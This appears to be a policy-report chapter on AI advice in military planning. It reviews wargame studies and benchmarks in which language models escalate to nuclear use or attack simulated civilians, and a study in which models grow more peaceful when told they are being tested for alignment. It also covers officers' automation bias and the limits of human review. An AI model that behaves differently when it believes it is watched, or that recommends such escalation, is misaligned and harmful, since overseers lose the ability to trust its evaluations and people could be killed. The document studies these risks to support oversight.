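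Hill and Blair begin with an example from the American Civil War. In 1863 General Ulysses S. Grant planned to march into enemy territory without a secure supply line and attack the city of Vicksburg from the rear. General William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect AI to propose plans that look as strange to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman.

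AI can find patterns in more data than a person could absorb, and it can practise against itself without copying human habits. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as pivotal. Hill and Blair argue that the more creative a program's advice is, the harder it will be to understand. Any explanation the program offered might be a comforting story, like the one parents tell about Santa Claus, unrelated to how it reached its answer. Commanders would then have to follow advice they don't understand or risk losing to an enemy who follows such advice.

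Go is a poor guide to how often strange military advice will be right, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo could play millions of games. A program that practises in a simulated war will learn the simulator's mistakes. Without a final score, people can't tell whether a plan that nobody understands is brilliant or terrible.

Vicksburg doesn't support the point about explanation either, because Grant could give reasons for his surprising plan. He had learned that his army could live off the surrounding farms, and he thought retreating to start again would look like a defeat and discourage the North. Sherman could understand those reasons even if he disagreed with them.

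A commander needs reasons for an AI's plan that the staff can check, but doesn't need to know how the AI came up with it, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how a colleague thought of it. If one reason is that the landing force can live on captured fuel for ten days, the staff can look up the depots. They can check this even if it had nothing to do with how the AI arrived at the plan. Advice without checkable reasons should be held to a much higher standard, particularly at senior levels, where there is usually time to ask for them.

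### What agreement between systems is worth

Hill and Blair's remedy is to have several independently developed AIs work on the same problem. If the AIs agree, their recommendation goes to the commander. If they disagree, people investigate. Hill and Blair model this on field artillery, where two teams calculate how to aim the gun, and it fires only if their answers match within a set tolerance.

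Suppose two systems each predict, yes or no, whether the neighbour will enter the war after a landing, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the chance is 0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9, which is 5.5 per cent when *r* is 0.5.

| Correlation of errors | Systems agree | Both wrong | Chance of error when they agree |
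|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 5.5% | 6% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

If the systems' errors are independent, agreement between them reduces the risk of a wrong answer from one in ten to about one in 80. The risk is still about one in 17 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. As the second column shows, systems that share more errors also agree more often, so a staff that judged the arrangement by how rarely the systems disagreed would prefer the worst version of it.

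These figures are invented, and the real correlation for military advice could be higher or lower. There is good reason to expect some correlation, because different companies train their models on much of the same public text, and the models at headquarters would use the same manuals and intelligence reports. An enemy who plants one convincing false report could mislead them all. The artillery check has the same weakness, because if the observer reports the wrong location, both teams will calculate matching answers and the shells will land in the wrong place.

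Artillery crews can remedy this by watching where the first shell lands and correcting their aim. Hill and Blair compare this to learning from disagreement between AIs. But the crew can measure how far the shell landed from the target, whereas comparing two AIs' answers shows only how much they differ, and both may be far from the truth.

The agreement rule would also tend to block the creative advice it was designed for. Suppose two independent systems each have a one in ten chance of finding a brilliant, unorthodox plan and a six in ten chance of proposing the standard one. Both will propose the standard plan 36 per cent of the time and the brilliant one 1 per cent of the time. The second system could instead assess the first one's plan, but it would need to recognise a good plan that no human expert can understand.

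Looking for disagreement is the more useful half of the proposal. If one system predicts that the neighbour will stay out and another that it will attack, the staff knows which assumption to examine first. The systems would be most helpful if they used different evidence, such as diplomatic reports for one and fuel deliveries to the neighbour's bases for the other. Hill and Blair want these checks to run at machine speed because they doubt that people could keep up. That makes sense for intercepting missiles, but a commander with two weeks to plan a landing has time to have people examine every important disagreement.

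Hill and Blair also want commanders to base their trust in an AI on experience of its results, as Sherman trusted Grant. Pfaff (2026) argues in *Fighting with Data* that past performance, reliability and transparency are not enough to judge such systems, and that the systems must also fit the environment they are used in. For example, a perfect record in 500 supply forecasts would not show that a program gives good advice in a nuclear crisis.

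### What matters more than rank

Whether AI advice suits a decision depends most on whether anyone can check the advice before acting on it. Checking can make up for a lack of precedents, as it does in mathematics, and for a model that can't explain its advice. Whether checking is possible depends on the question and the time available, and neither is closely tied to rank.

| Question | Who asks | Can staff check the answer in time? | Sensible use of AI |
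|---|---|---|---|
| How many missiles would be left for another war? | Defence minister | Yes, against stock records and rates of use | Calculate the answer |
| Would a landing bring the neighbour into the war? | Combatant commander | Only parts of it | Find evidence on both sides, and give a forecast with its uncertainty |
| How long will the battalion take to reach the river? | Brigade commander | Yes, with a route-planning program | Calculate the answer |
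| Is the van near the bridge carrying soldiers? | Brigade staff officer | Often not | Flag the van, and get another look before anyone fires |
| Is the ally's territory worth a wider war? | Head of government | There is no fact to check | Set out the consequences, and leave the choice to the government |

If nobody can check the advice, the staff should next consider what happens if it is wrong. A corps can redirect a drone an hour after sending it to the wrong hill, but it can't recall an artillery shell. The staff should also ask whether the enemy could have influenced the data and whether someone with authority has set the goal. An AI recommendation on whether to accept 500 casualties or 1,000 is premature if no one has told the system what the objective is worth.

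Rank still matters, because senior decisions involve more questions whose answers nobody can check, and their consequences are harder to reverse. But few senior decisions consist entirely of such questions. The choice between the river and the coast depends on tides, fuel, shipping and road conditions as well as the neighbour's intentions. A staff can use AI heavily on the first four and cautiously on the last, provided the brief to the commander keeps them separate. If the software combines all five into a single score, the commander can't tell how much of it rests on a guess about the neighbour's intentions.

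## What do language models recommend in simulated crises?

A government under pressure may ask a language model whether a hostile neighbour will join a war, even though its staff can't look up the answer. The closest public evidence on how the model would respond comes from simulated crises, in which researchers describe a confrontation, give the model a list of permitted actions and record what it picks. Most researchers then measure escalation, meaning any step that makes a conflict more violent or spreads it further. In some experiments the model plays a national leader, while in others it advises one, which is closer to the work of a headquarters staff.

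### Two experiments from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. The countries could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. They scored escalation by adding points for hostile acts and subtracting points for conciliatory ones.

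All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly during the game. Violent acts were less common than peaceful ones, but most of the models occasionally did something extreme with little warning. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a later study with similar results for 12 newer models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. Rivera's experiment had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have escalated less.

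Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, made that comparison. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, in which small Chinese militia vessels confront a US aircraft carrier and its escorts. In the first move, the teams, acting as the president's advisers, recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI weapon. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan for China's reaction. The options ranged from diplomacy to invasion.

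GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game, each simulating whole teams of six people. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up and compared how often the models and the human experts chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on nine. By this measure the newer models were less like the experts, although significant differences are harder to detect when answers are erratic.

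In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to use the AI weapon for targeting. The models did not reliably follow the president's intent. The president's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis. Adding these to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often. Protecting service members might justify this, but avoiding escalation would call for firing less. The simulated teams also agreed with one another too readily, and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices.

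### Models in command

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a much richer game for newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

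In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the game's random accidents turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, so some of the recorded escalation was accidental.

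GPT-5.2's record was more complicated than the headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI that Panda and Reddie (2026) mention in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. In open-ended games it was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. When the scenario had a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six games out of eight. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. Luck may explain some of it too, since the 21 games were spread over seven scenarios.

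A simpler game gave a similar result. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models went to war in 65 per cent of the basic games, in 81 per cent of those with more players, and in every game they knew would last exactly ten rounds. Game theorists would expect cooperation to break down in that last case, because nobody can retaliate after the final round. Letting the models communicate made war less common.

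The way a prompt presents the crisis also affects what models recommend. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the US, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, stressing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its original level.

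*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measures simulated harm to civilians, which an escalation score does not show. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acting for the countries involved. Drinkall counted attacks on civilian objects, which the law of war forbids, and assigned simulated civilian casualties to the models' choices. All three models attacked civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The models were off-the-shelf, and Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how a system adapted for military use would behave.

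League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The researchers expected a war, based on the results of Rivera and colleagues and of Payne, but over several turns the players avoided one and went no further than nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson argue that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

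One possible reason models act recklessly in these simulations is that they are playing reckless characters. Payne's prompts described one country's leader as unpredictable, and told some leaders that their opportunity might not come again. A headquarters sometimes wants a model to play such a character, because an opponent that never escalated would be useless for practice. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI played Russia against people from NATO countries and kept them under effective pressure. But a model's behaviour as an opponent is weak evidence of what it would advise.

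### Models as advisers

Researchers from CSIS and Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge, have asked models directly for advice in two benchmarks. The first, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025), used 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, each with two or three possible responses. Substituting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions for seven models. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended more forceful action to the US and Britain than to China and Russia.

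The second benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), has 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis or conflict. In those 76, the model recommends one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 responses across the benchmark.

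Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The prompts may have encouraged some of them, since two-thirds of the escalation prompts said that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. For three of the eight models, at least one version of this wording significantly increased nuclear recommendations, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

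The advice was also unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time, which could account for some of the disagreement, but advice that depends on the order of the options is still unreliable. Consistent models weren't always cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight on escalation, and it recommended both no escalation and nuclear use more often than any other model.

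Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a good adviser might say, such as "consult the ally first" or "find out more". When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of their escalation answers. When they did, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

Models gave much more extreme advice in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026). Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over a fictional resource. They chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a launch would win immediately. Touchent told the models that their leadership expected to win, and did not mention civilians. He tested three situations, from losing badly to winning comfortably,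 in four languages, and ran each combination 30 times.

GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in every English run where their country was already winning comfortably. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation, but did in 90 per cent of runs where its country was losing.

### One model, different advice

GPT-5.2 took part in Payne's crisis game, the nuclear benchmark and Touchent's resource contest, and its choices depended heavily on the set-up.

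| Test | GPT-5.2's role | Set-up | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis game, open-ended | Leader | No deadline | Tactical weapons in 17% of games |
| Crisis game, deadline | Leader | Fixed final turn | Tactical weapons in every game |
| Nuclear benchmark | Adviser | Five options, no score | Recommended in under 2% of escalation answers |
| Resource contest, in English | Adviser | Told to win, no retaliation possible | Recommended in every run |

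A headquarters might trust GPT-5.2 in a nuclear crisis if it read only the third row, but would ban it if it read only the fourth. The two advisory tests differ in too many ways to show which feature of the set-up mattered most.

Much smaller changes can also alter the advice. When its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Telling a model with an English prompt to reason in English should have made little difference, yet the launch rate was more than twice as high with that instruction as without it.

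*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found a similar effect in 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a war and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. The chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost could each be high or low, giving 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times, and the average rating was 20.7.

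Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models in the original experiment, but after the sentence was added, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 of the 20, mainly because the chance of success and domestic support became less influential.

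As Chupilkin notes, this doesn't show that any model was deceptive. It is still a problem for a defence ministry that tests a model before buying it, because a model that detects that it is being tested may look more peaceful than it will be in use. The ministry could reduce that risk by making some tests look like ordinary staff work.

### What would people have done?

Without a human comparison, it's hard to know whether a model is unusually aggressive or the scenario would push anyone towards force. Besides the 2024 game with national security experts, the main comparison comes from *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026). Solopova, Skorik and colleagues gave six models the briefings and options from four simulations that students at US universities had played. The simulations covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire.

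In the first round, the model most similar to the students picked the same action as they did 54 per cent of the time, and the least similar model 25 per cent of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation over time was not unique to AI. Agreement with the students does not show that a model gives good advice, because none of them had run a war.

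The models emphasised stability and cooperation in their explanations even as the actions they chose became more severe. In Payne's game, GPT-5.2 described a series of nuclear strikes as "controlled". A staff should therefore judge a recommendation by what it would do, because its tone is a poor guide to how cautious it is.

Games also lack real stakes. Payne suggests that models escalate partly because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier research on American attempts to replace human wargamers with computer models, which made play more "rational" but also led to more nuclear use. The experts and students in these studies also knew that nobody would die, so their choices are an imperfect guide to what a government would do. The historical record is imperfect too, because, as Payne points out, luck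 might partly explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

### What has changed since 2024

Newer models reason better about a crisis, but they are not consistently more restrained. The models of 2024 could barely simulate an argument between advisers. Payne's newer models bluffed, managed their reputations and often forecast their opponents' moves well, but they still used nuclear weapons in almost every game. Models also still differ greatly from one another. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different advice on escalation.

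A company's earlier models, however, are a poor guide to how its next one will behave. Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the most escalatory models in the 2025 benchmark, but Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model in the 2026 benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the least escalatory models in 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4, released between them, threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64 per cent of its games against itself and the other simulated leaders in Payne's study.

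The differences in advice between countries have also shifted. In the 2025 benchmark, models often gave the US more forceful advice than they gave China or Russia. In 2026 they recommended nuclear threats or use least often for the US, at about 10 per cent, and most often for North Korea, at 31 per cent. This may not be a real reversal, because the first benchmark covered force in general and the second covered nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues add that some differences may be appropriate. For example, Pakistan, which had the second-highest rate, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

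Even the newest models named here, Chupilkin's, are older than GPT-6, so a headquarters would have to test the model it planned to use.

### When escalation is the right advice

A high rate of escalation doesn't by itself show that the advice is bad. In the river operation, an adviser that always recommended against crossing would score well on escalation, but the invader would keep the ally's territory. A credible threat can also prevent a war. In Payne's open-ended games, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would not respond forcefully and exploited its restraint.

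*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple changes that a user with little expertise could make to reduce escalation. They showed promise in a 14-day game with 27 permitted actions. But the researchers did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so the models that escalated less may also have been worse at defending their countries' interests.

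Winning a game doesn't make the advice good either. Payne's game counted a victory even if the winner used nuclear weapons to get it. Opponents, which were also models, de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks, so these were less effective than the win rates might suggest. Touchent's contest was designed so that launching was always the winning move. A model that launched was following its prompt, but we would expect a human adviser to object to destroying a defenceless country in a contest that was already won.

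A headquarters can partly test a model's advice without first deciding how much force is right. It can change facts that should matter, such as the expected number of civilian deaths, and check whether the advice changes sensibly. It can also reword the question, translate it or reorder the options, and check whether the advice stays the same. Some switching between options is harmless if they are almost equally good. But that is rarely true of a nuclear threat and a decision not to escalate, so if a model recommends one and then the other on the same facts, at least one recommendation is probably wrong.

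## Do officers weigh AI advice or defer to it?

Inconsistent advice from a model does little harm if the officer reading it can tell good advice from bad. Officers can fail at this through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence or one's own judgement, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it.

Relying too much on a machine and wrongly rejecting its output can both kill people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures, made worse by the habit of relying on the system's automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According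 to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Automation bias can lead an officer to act on a wrong recommendation or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. In the river operation, a colonel might send troops to a crossing site that the software wrongly marks as undefended. A combatant commander might miss the hostile neighbour's mobilisation because no agent flagged it.

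### What a person needs in order to disagree

Requiring a person to approve each step protects against bad advice only if that person has the time, information and skill to disagree. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer monitoring an early-warning system, decided its report of an American missile attack was false. He knew the system was new and untested, and he had time to doubt it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, asks what he would have done if a modern system had shown him dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

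The group also argues that someone who must approve a thousand targets in a day is only rubber-stamping them. A 12-hour shift without breaks would allow 43 seconds per target. In that time, an officer might confirm that a picture shows a tank but could not find out who lives in the house beside it.

Extra time doesn't help an officer evaluate AI advice if the screen shows only a recommendation and a confidence score, since the officer has nothing to compare them with. The officer also has to be able to interpret the information provided. Someone who has never planned a river crossing may read the whole plan without noticing that it provides only half the bridging equipment the division needs.

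Better software can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose an older system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch half the errors, so they miss errors in 5 per cent of its answers. A newer system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, but its users have come to trust it and catch only a tenth of the errors, so they miss errors in 1.8 per cent of its answers. The headquarters is better off with the newer system, but its human check has almost stopped working. If an enemy then corrupts the data and the error rate jumps, the users will probably be slow to notice.

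### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to AI advice in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

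People with a little knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Harder rounds raised the chance of a change by about 3.5 percentage points, while describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by only 1.7 points.

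But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The curve is therefore good evidence of who relies on AI, but weaker evidence of who relies on it too much.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves.

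When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. The paper's more prominent figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, appear to be lower because they also count rounds in which the AI was right. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers allowed for skill. They suspect that West Point's training helped but can't prove it. Another difference between the groups is that the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

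Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no significant difference. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Officers who rely on such descriptions need the people who test and sell the software to describe it honestly.

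The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, which would mean that aversion was far more common than bias. These figures are probably misleading, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was already right and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and AI advice came in four rounds out of nine, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The percentages are based on 516, which is nearly all of them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

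Everyone in these experiments also gave an answer before seeing the advice. Staff officers often see the AI's answer first, as when the War College team asked Donovan for a plan and then built its thinking on the reply. People who have already committed to an answer are probably harder to sway, so the experiments may understate how much a staff would defer to a draft it saw first. A commander could reduce this risk by having planners write down their preferred option before they read the AI's.

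### What future generals say they trust

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. The US military chooses its generals and admirals from officers like these. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes one survey, in which a baseline group read about a military AI without being told what decisions it was used for or who oversaw it. The other officers read about one used for either tactical or strategic decisions, with either people or machines overseeing it.

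Compared with the baseline, officers' trust was 18.8 per cent lower for strategic decisions under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower under human oversight. Human oversight seems to have reduced their distrust of strategic uses without removing it. Officers also supported tactical AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it, with support about 6.5 per cent above the baseline.

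In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko explains the gap by saying that senior officers have learned to support technology they don't trust because military leaders describe it as decisive. If he is right, distrust may not do much to protect a headquarters from bad advice. A colonel who privately doubts a recommendation may still follow it when the general has told everyone to use the software.

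*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a second survey, with nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer read nine descriptions of a military AI with randomly chosen features and rated their trust in each system. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Trust was lowest, at 0.47, for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. Whether China or an ally used the same technology made little difference.

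Lushenko presents these results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions. But the officers read about an Army technology on the ground, in the air or in space that might carry out strikes or collect intelligence. They saw no advice on whether to widen a war. Their answers show what they want from military AI broadly. A general who wants precise, supervised AI may still accept a persuasive but wrong campaign plan from it.

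### Does seniority help?

Older officers do at least say they are more sceptical. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko reports that he gave a similar survey to nearly 500 cadets training to become officers at universities across the US. They trusted AI more than the war college officers did, and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly if the systems contributed a lot to the mission. In the podcast, the philosopher Robert Sparrow warns against deferring to young people because they grew up with computers. Familiarity may have taught them how the technology works or stopped them noticing what is wrong with it.

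Evidence on how officers behave when given AI advice is scarce, and a survey of attitudes can't establish that a sceptical colonel would catch more errors than a trusting cadet. In 2022 Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg noted in *Algorithms and Influence* that relatively little research had examined whether and how AI affects military decisions. Four years later Kahn and colleagues described their West Point study as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population. They list mid-career and senior officers among the groups that researchers should test next.

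Their AI adviser also told cadets only whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. A language model can give a general two pages of reasons, which might help the general find a mistake or might make a bad recommendation more convincing. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs encourage users to check the output independently.

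A better experiment would give serving colonels and captains the same plan with a serious error in it, such as sending tanks over a bridge too weak to hold them. The researchers would tell half of each group that a major wrote the plan and the other half that an AI did. They would also vary how much time the officers had and whether they could see the source documents. Some plans would have no errors, to measure how often officers rejected good advice. This would test whether rank improves judgement or only changes what officers say about AI.

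Until someone runs such an experiment, we can only reason about how seniority affects deference to AI advice. A general has seen plans fail and can refuse a recommendation, ask for another or delay the operation, whereas a captain who distrusts the software may have to follow it anyway. But the captain may be looking at the drone video, while the general sees one line in a brief, based on several rounds of summaries. Experience helps the general notice an odd plan, but to catch a false claim that sounds plausible, the general needs staff who have seen the evidence and feel free to object.

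The most senior leaders usually decide as a group. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) uses a simulated Chinese blockade of Taiwan to examine how AI could affect the speed of a US government's decisions, its perception of events, and groupthink, the tendency of a group to agree too readily. AI could speed up decisions by producing assessments in seconds, or slow them down if a cabinet argues about whether to believe those assessments. It could reduce groupthink by giving a doubtful minister grounds to speak up, or worsen it by making it harder to oppose colleagues whose view the AI supports.

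Senior officers also influence deference by setting the rules for everyone else. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator. They think the way officers used Israel's Lavender system reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted, and that early press reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. If officers were following their commanders' standards, training them to be more sceptical would not have fixed the main problem.

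### Can anyone check the output?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, doubts that human review can make this technology safe. She says in the institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation", because when a model bases a conclusion on thousands of data points, a person can't go through them all to check whether the conclusion is wrong.

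Commanders can't check everything their human staff produce either. A corps commander accepts the intelligence officer's summary without rereading the 4,000 reports behind it, even though some of those summaries are wrong. Advice can therefore be usable even when the commander can't check every fact in it.

The reply is fair, but the comparison fails in several ways. A commander can ask a major which parts of an estimate are guesses, and the major usually remembers. A model's answer to the same question may be one of the comforting stories that Hill and Blair warned about. The commander has also worked with the major for months and knows, for example, that the major is careful about fuel but careless about maps. The supplier of an AI system can replace the model overnight, and the new model may have different weaknesses.

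If five headquarters use the same model, it may misread the same report in all of them, whereas five intelligence officers reading the same reports will misread different ones and may correct one another. Software can also produce far more options than anyone has time to question, as it did in the Air Force's tests.

Checking a random sample of a model's summaries is a good way to learn whether the model is reliable, but it will probably miss an error in any one report. Suppose a model has summarised 4,000 reports and misread 2 per cent of them. An analyst who rereads 100 reports at random has about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). But if the plan depends on one particular report, the sample has only a 2.5 per cent chance of including it.

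Working backwards from the plan is better. The staff can list the few claims that would change the commander's decision if they were false, such as "the far bank has no mines", and trace each one to the original report. This requires software that links every claim to its source. Tracing claims won't reveal a report that the model left out, so another analyst has to search the originals for evidence against the plan without seeing the summary first.

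Khlaaf is therefore right that a person can't verify the whole output, and that signing off on it may protect nobody. Her argument is strongest when the conclusion comes from a pattern across thousands of data points, as with Lavender's ratings of suspected militants, because no single report can settle whether a rating is right. It is weaker for advice on a river crossing, where a patrol can check for mines.

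### Losing the skill to disagree

These checks depend on officers who could do some of the work themselves. Emelia Probasco of CSET discusses the danger to that ability in *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (*Foreign Affairs*, August 2026), which covers how the growing use of AI in operations and training could affect military decision-making and human judgement.

Some lost skills may not matter, such as calculating a convoy's movement time by hand when a reliable program can do it. But the commander who picks a course of action at the sixth step of the Army's planning process has usually spent years doing the earlier steps as a junior officer. A major who has written 50 plans and seen ten of them fail in exercises has learned which assumptions to distrust. A major who has only approved an AI agent's drafts may know how a plan should be formatted but be unable to tell when it is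 bad.

The damage to officers' skills could take decades to reach the top ranks. Today's generals learned to plan without language models, so a headquarters that adopts AI now still has experienced people to catch the AI's mistakes. The captains now learning to plan with agents may not become generals until the 2040s. Good results in the first few years would therefore be weak evidence that the arrangement can last.

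Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites new research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a task can become worse at doing it themselves. It also quotes Admiral Pierre Vandier, one of NATO's two supreme commanders, who said that people who use AI more will use their brains differently. That change need not be for the worse, since an officer freed from formatting slides might spend the time war-gaming the plan. Direct evidence about military planning is still missing. To get it, researchers would have to follow similar groups of officers for years, some planning with AI and some without, and regularly test how well both groups plan without it.

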